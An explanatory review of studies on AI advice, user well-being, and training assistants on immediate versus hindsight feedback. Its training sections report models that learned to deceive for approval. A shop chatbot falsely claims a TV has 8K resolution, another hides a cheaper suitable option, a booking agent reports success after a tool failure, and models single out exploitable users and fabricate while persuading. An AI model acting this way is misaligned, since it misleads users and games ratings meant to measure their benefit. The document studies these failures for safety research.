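If users act on an assistant's advice, a company might take that as a sign that the advice benefits them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most discussed a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the advice group said they had followed its advice.

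In the control group, 59.5 percent also said they had followed advice, so the 16-point difference between the groups is a better estimate of what the advice sessions added. People may say yes easily, or may have counted minor advice, such as a gardening tip. They also don't seem to follow advice blindly. In an experiment described in *Tailored to you* (2026), few people adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

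The advice group reported lower well-being right after the conversation than the control group, which had chatted about hobbies. That difference was gone by the follow-up, so people acted on the advice without becoming measurably better off. A filter removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, and each person had only one session, so the trial can't rule out harm from worse advice or longer use. Users whose assistant had personal details about them reported higher well-being than those whose assistant did not, and more of them said they had followed its advice (77.7 percent versus 73.6 percent).

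### Trials of everyday use

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*).

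People talked longest with the engaging voice, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those with either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than those with text. But matching people by usage partly undoes the random assignment. Five minutes a day is above average for text and below average for the engaging voice, so people who spend that long on text are keener users than those who spend that long with the voice. Keener users may be more prone to dependence with any chatbot.

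The heaviest users were lonelier, but the researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so the trial can't show whether heavy use was the cause. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't rule out that the season caused both changes.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Emotional state and broader well-being didn't change significantly. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI.

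The result concerns AI use in general more than flattery, since 84 percent of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Participants also knew they were giving up AI and may have expected to become more sociable. Only people who would accept $40 a week to stop could take part, which may have excluded those most attached to their assistants.

### Intentions and self-reports as outcomes

Most outcomes in these experiments are answers to questions. A participant who says she should apologize is making an aspirational evaluation, and she may be saying it partly to look good. Researchers who use her answer to show that flattery did harm are checking one judgment against another.

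Random assignment solves part of this problem. If both groups exaggerate their willingness to apologize by the same amount, the exaggeration cancels out when researchers compare them. But it doesn't cancel out if the assistant changes which answer looks good. Suppose everyone's real willingness is 4 on a seven-point scale, and only the people the assistant criticized add half a point to seem contrite. The researchers would find a gap of 0.5, about the size of the gap Cheng and colleagues found in their experiment on real conflicts, even if both groups went on to apologize equally often.

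Zhao and colleagues compared some participants' reports of their AI use with their ChatGPT records. Two weeks after the trial, people who had given up AI for two weeks reported using it less than the one-day group did, by 0.43 standard deviations. Yet among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups didn't differ significantly in messages sent or time spent. The records cover only ChatGPT and vary a lot between people, so they don't prove that the reports were wrong. But a researcher with only the reports would have concluded that the break had a lasting effect on use.

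*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) measured a choice with real consequences. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how to split the prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed how they split the money. The advantage of this measure is that being generous meant giving up part of the prize, whereas people can say they should apologize without doing it. The closest equivalent for the conflicts in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment would be to ask the other person some weeks later whether the participant had apologized.

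## Training experiments with immediate and delayed feedback

Cheng and colleagues instructed their assistant to agree. In a training experiment, researchers instead reward a model with one kind of feedback and then measure how it behaves. If two copies of a model learn from ratings collected at different times, the timing probably explains any large difference in their behavior. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with chatbots that advise shoppers.

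### A shop assistant rated before or after the outcome

In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants to pay as little as possible. The shop has three sets, and only the chatbot can see their features. The customer asks the chatbot about them, then buys one or leaves. Under the usual method, the customer rates the service at this point. In the new method, the customer first learns whether the set meets the requirement from a world model, which is a language model that simulates what happens next, and then rates the service. The researchers train the chatbot to earn high ratings.

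Llama-3.1-70B, one of Meta's language models, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and judged the service, so no people took part in the training. It compared pairs of conversations from two shops, and each smaller Llama model was trained on 10,000 of these comparisons.

To check whether customers did well, the researchers calculated a "true utility" for each decision. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a set that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable set scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

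In one example, set A cost $1,860 and set C cost $1,438, and both had 8K resolution. Set B cost $1,010, and its resolution wasn't specified. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended C.

In a typical result from Liang and colleagues, training a small Llama model on immediate ratings raised simulated customers' satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 but lowered their true utility to −0.71. The same model trained with hindsight reached a true utility of 0.18.

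### Why false hopes stop paying

The foresight value of a conversation is the benefit the customer expects, given what she believes when it ends. The hindsight value is the benefit the world model predicts from what she does next. Write $z$ for her state of mind after the conversation, $s$ for the facts about the sets, and $EU(s, z)$ for how well she can expect to do if the facts are $s$ and she acts on $z$. In simplified notation, the two values are:

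$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

Here $b$ is her belief about the facts and $P$ is the world model's prediction of them. The chatbot can change $b$ by talking to her, but it can't change $P$ if the researchers don't let the world model use the conversation to predict the facts.

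Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that set B has 8K resolution. If it does, buying B scores 1, and buying C scores only 0.70 because she could have paid less. If it doesn't, B scores −1 and C scores 1.

| What the chatbot says about B | She buys | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has 8K resolution | B | 1 | −0.6 |
| Its resolution is unknown | C | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Immediate ratings reward the false claim slightly more than the truth. Hindsight ratings penalize the false claim because it still affects what she buys but no longer affects how good the purchase looks.

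This can work even if the world model is inaccurate. If it estimated the chance at 60 percent, the hindsight values would be 0.2 for B and 0.82 for C, so the chatbot would still learn to give the truthful answer, C. At 95 percent, it would learn to recommend B. Errors in the world model can lead to bad advice, but the chatbot can't produce those errors by misleading the customer. When Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot's own model as the world model, true utility was 0.12, still far better than with immediate ratings.

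The method is weaker when the customer learns only about the item she bought, because her feedback in hindsight can't discourage the assistant from hiding alternatives she never hears about. Liang and colleagues report that a hindsight-trained chatbot told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only suitable one, though a $770 model would also have met her requirement. The customer would learn that her dishwasher was suitable and probably rate the service highly.

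### The test with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of a Llama model, one trained on immediate ratings and the other with hindsight. Each person received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

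| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The two versions received almost the same immediate ratings, so a company that compared the versions by those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one.

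The experiment used only ten shopping scenarios with replies generated in advance, so the 200 results are less independent than the reported significance tests assume. Participants also did not buy a real television, but learned the outcome from a screen during a study that took about five minutes. Their second rating therefore measures their reaction to being told the outcome more than their experience of living with a purchase.

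The simulated judge is another possible weakness. In a separate check, 30 people evaluated each of ten scenarios, and the judge preferred the same shop as the majority every time. But a judge that agreed with the majority only 90 percent of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about a third of the time. Judging whether a shop assistant told the truth is also easier than judging whether someone needed comfort after a quarrel. Simulated users can be unrealistic in other ways too. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained as assistants are poor at imitating users, and that better assistants are worse at it. GPT-4o's performance in coding and math conversations fell from 74.6 to 57.4 percent when a model built to imitate users replaced an assistant model in the user's role.

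### Missing knowledge and temptation

The shoppers wanted a particular feature before, during and after the conversation, and their ratings changed because they learned something. Liang and colleagues' theory likewise treats a person's preferences as fixed. The study therefore shows that hindsight can correct for missing knowledge, but not that it can correct for temptation.

The woman who wants one more episode at midnight already knows she will be tired tomorrow, so she would learn nothing new if the video service simulated her morning and described it to her. She would still weigh a pleasure of 10 against 0.6 times a harm of 14, or 8.4, and approve of the extra episode.

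A real delay might help, because by morning she is feeling the tiredness. If she still gives last night's pleasure its full value, she rates the episode at −4, which matches her long-run view and so corrects for present bias. But if she no longer cares about the pleasure, she rates the episode at −14, which overcorrects. She would then also give a negative rating to an episode that brought her 10 of pleasure and only 2 of tiredness.

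Researchers could test this by repeating the shop experiment with customers who know all the facts and are offered a tempting option they had previously said they wanted to avoid. One model would learn from immediate ratings, a second from immediate ratings given after a simulated outcome, and a third from ratings given the next day. If only the third model stopped promoting the tempting option, the delay would matter more than the information.

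### Training on simulated approval

Before the shop experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on immediate approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Simulated users rated conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The models, which were small by today's standards, learned to win approval by agreeing with users or misleading them. In one setting, the model learned to say a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed and the user couldn't see the error.

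In another setting, even when only 2 percent of simulated users rewarded such behavior, the model learned to recognize them and behaved well with everyone else. Filtering the training data with another model helped in some settings, but in the booking task it led the trained model to discourage users from booking rather than lie to them. Tests for sycophancy often failed to detect the change.

The researchers designed these users to reward bad behavior, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such ratings but doesn't measure how often real people give them. Meta's later training on real users' heart reactions had milder effects. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) provides some evidence that the effects of training on simulated people carry over to real ones. Models trained to make simulated customers buy a product also got better at writing descriptions that made real people more likely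 to buy it.

Waiting until the end of a conversation doesn't solve the problem if the outcome is a poor measure of benefit. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded for how much they changed somebody's beliefs. Training on that outcome alone substantially increased misaligned behavior, including fabrication. Rewards that also accounted for how the model persuaded people, combined with explicit guidance and a better starting model, improved both its conduct and its persuasiveness. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that better replies in simulated marketing conversations didn't necessarily bring more sales. A sale comes later than a thumbs-up, but it may be no better a measure of whether the customer is better off.

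### The user's next message as hindsight

Users often explain what was wrong with a response in their next message, which arrives sooner than a survey answer. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, classified user messages from over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 26.5 percent of the messages, users tried a request again and included feedback, while only 1.25 percent expressed praise or satisfaction. Users therefore seem to write corrections far more often than they tap a heart icon.

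Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use these messages without turning them into ratings. They show the model the user's next message and calculate how likely it would have been to write each word of its reply if it had known what the user would say. The training signal for word $y_i$ is:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

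Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to the word, $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the next message and $y_{<i}$ is the reply up to that word. Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a full sentence and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of an extra word from 50 to 5 percent, the signal for that word is −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in future. If the next message is about an unrelated subject, the probabilities change very little and the model learns almost nothing from it.

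The researchers trained four small models on about 14,000 real conversations, mostly selected from a larger collection because they contained feedback. The models generally improved on tests of instruction-following and general replies. For example, one model's win rate on a benchmark scored by an automatic judge rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent. Another model, however, got slightly worse at math and coding. These tests don't measure whether users benefited from the replies.

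How much hindsight the next message contains depends on the task. A programmer who reports an error has already run the code, but the woman who has just read a flattering reply about her sister hasn't yet acted on it, so her thanks would reinforce the flattery. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that follow-up messages may reward evasive or misleading answers. They also reversed a simulated user's preferred writing style after 250 exchanges and found that the model quickly adapted. That is useful for writing style, but a model that adapts so readily could also be candid with the woman on Monday and merely comfort her on Friday if her preference changed.

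Jin and colleagues try to add a longer view by summarizing each user's past conversations in a "persona", which they use when scoring possible replies. But the summary comes from many in-the-moment requests. If a user sought agreement after every quarrel, the persona might record that she likes agreement, even if she regretted it each time.

A conversation also doesn't show how the user would have reacted to replies the model didn't send. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) asks a simulated user how it would have answered each discarded draft. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates the rest of the conversation after a possible reply and rewards the reply based on what follows. In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025), a simulated user scores single replies and another model judges satisfaction with the whole five-turn conversation. The method trained for both timescales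 scored highest on whole-conversation satisfaction with both a simulated child and a simulated expert, while each of the other methods suited only one of these users. Five turns are still too few to show whether the woman's message to her sister made the quarrel worse.

### Asking again two days later

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected delayed ratings from people using assistants in everyday life. For two weeks, eight people used a browser extension that prompted them to rate certain conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and to rate them again when they received an email that seemed related. Participants rated 71 of 182 conversations both times, on average 44 hours apart.

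Trust changed in 40 of the 71 pairs and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the employer had repealed it. The result is only suggestive, because the drop in trust barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.045) and the other four measures did not reach it. Most of the conversations were about homework and few were about relationships. An email on the same topic also doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice.

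The researchers measured ratings but didn't train a model on them. No one seems to have published an experiment comparing a chat assistant trained on real people's ratings from days later with one trained on their immediate ratings.

### Few replies and unclear credit

Waiting longer to collect a rating can capture more of the outcome. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a rating can miss if people discount the future exponentially. If each day counts 10 percent less than the one before, events after the first week can account for up to 43 percent of the possible difference in value, and events after 30 days for up to about 4 percent. But longer waits also make ratings harder to collect and interpret in practice.

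Kuaishou's users ignored nearly all questionnaires about videos they had just seen, and a question about last month's advice would probably get an even lower response rate. A paid panel is more realistic. At the browser study's rate, about 1,100 people could provide 10,000 delayed ratings in two weeks. But each rating would cover one reply, with no alternative to compare it with, and people who agree to let software monitor their conversations may not resemble other users.

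Participants also needed help remembering what they had asked and which parts of the answer they had used. The extension showed them the original conversation, and some shared their browsing history. Repeated surveys can change a person's judgment. One participant said they made her more aware of how often the assistant affirmed her.

Even a truthful delayed rating may not show which reply affected the outcome. Suppose one candid conversation raises the chance of a reconciliation from 50 to 60 percent. A standard experiment would need about 390 people in each group to detect the difference. If ten replies contributed equally, each would raise the chance by one percentage point, and detecting the effect of a single reply would take about 39,000 people per group. Han and colleagues similarly warn that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model than hearts.

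*RELACE* (2026) offers a partial solution for AI agents that carry out long tasks. It compares how likely the model was to take each action with how likely it would have been if it had known the final result. This resembles Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, but uses the final result instead of the user's next message. It requires a record of the result, which an agent's computer can often supply, but the woman's assistant has no record of what her sister said on the phone.

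### Lucky outcomes and changed preferences

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time. If the assistant gives sensible advice and the sister reacts badly for reasons nobody could have foreseen, the woman may rate the advice as bad. Over many users, much of this luck averages out, so it mainly adds noise. The bigger danger is advice that usually works but occasionally does serious harm. If it pleases 95 people out of 100 and the other five stop using the assistant, the delayed ratings will be excellent because those five never submit one.

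Simulation has an advantage here because a developer can generate many outcomes for the same reply and average them, including the rare bad ones. But this requires a world model that reflects how often they happen. The shop experiment had a record of every product's features, which nobody has for family quarrels. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complex situations will need better forms of simulation.

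Neither waiting nor simulation solves the problem of preferences that the assistant has changed. Williams and colleagues list people's changeable emotions, beliefs and preferences among the weaknesses a model could exploit to get good feedback. Feedback given in hindsight removes the reward for creating false expectations about an outcome, but not the reward for changing what the person wants. If months of one-sided replies have led the woman to care less about her sister, she may be satisfied with advice that ended the relationship.

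A developer could ask users at the start what they would consider a good result, then judge later outcomes by their answers. The woman might have written that she wanted to stay close to her sister, and her later satisfaction wouldn't change that. But people change their minds for good reasons, and she may have realized that the relationship was harming her. Randomly assigning users to different versions of an assistant could show whether one version causes more people to give up on their relatives, but someone would still have to decide whether those people were better off.
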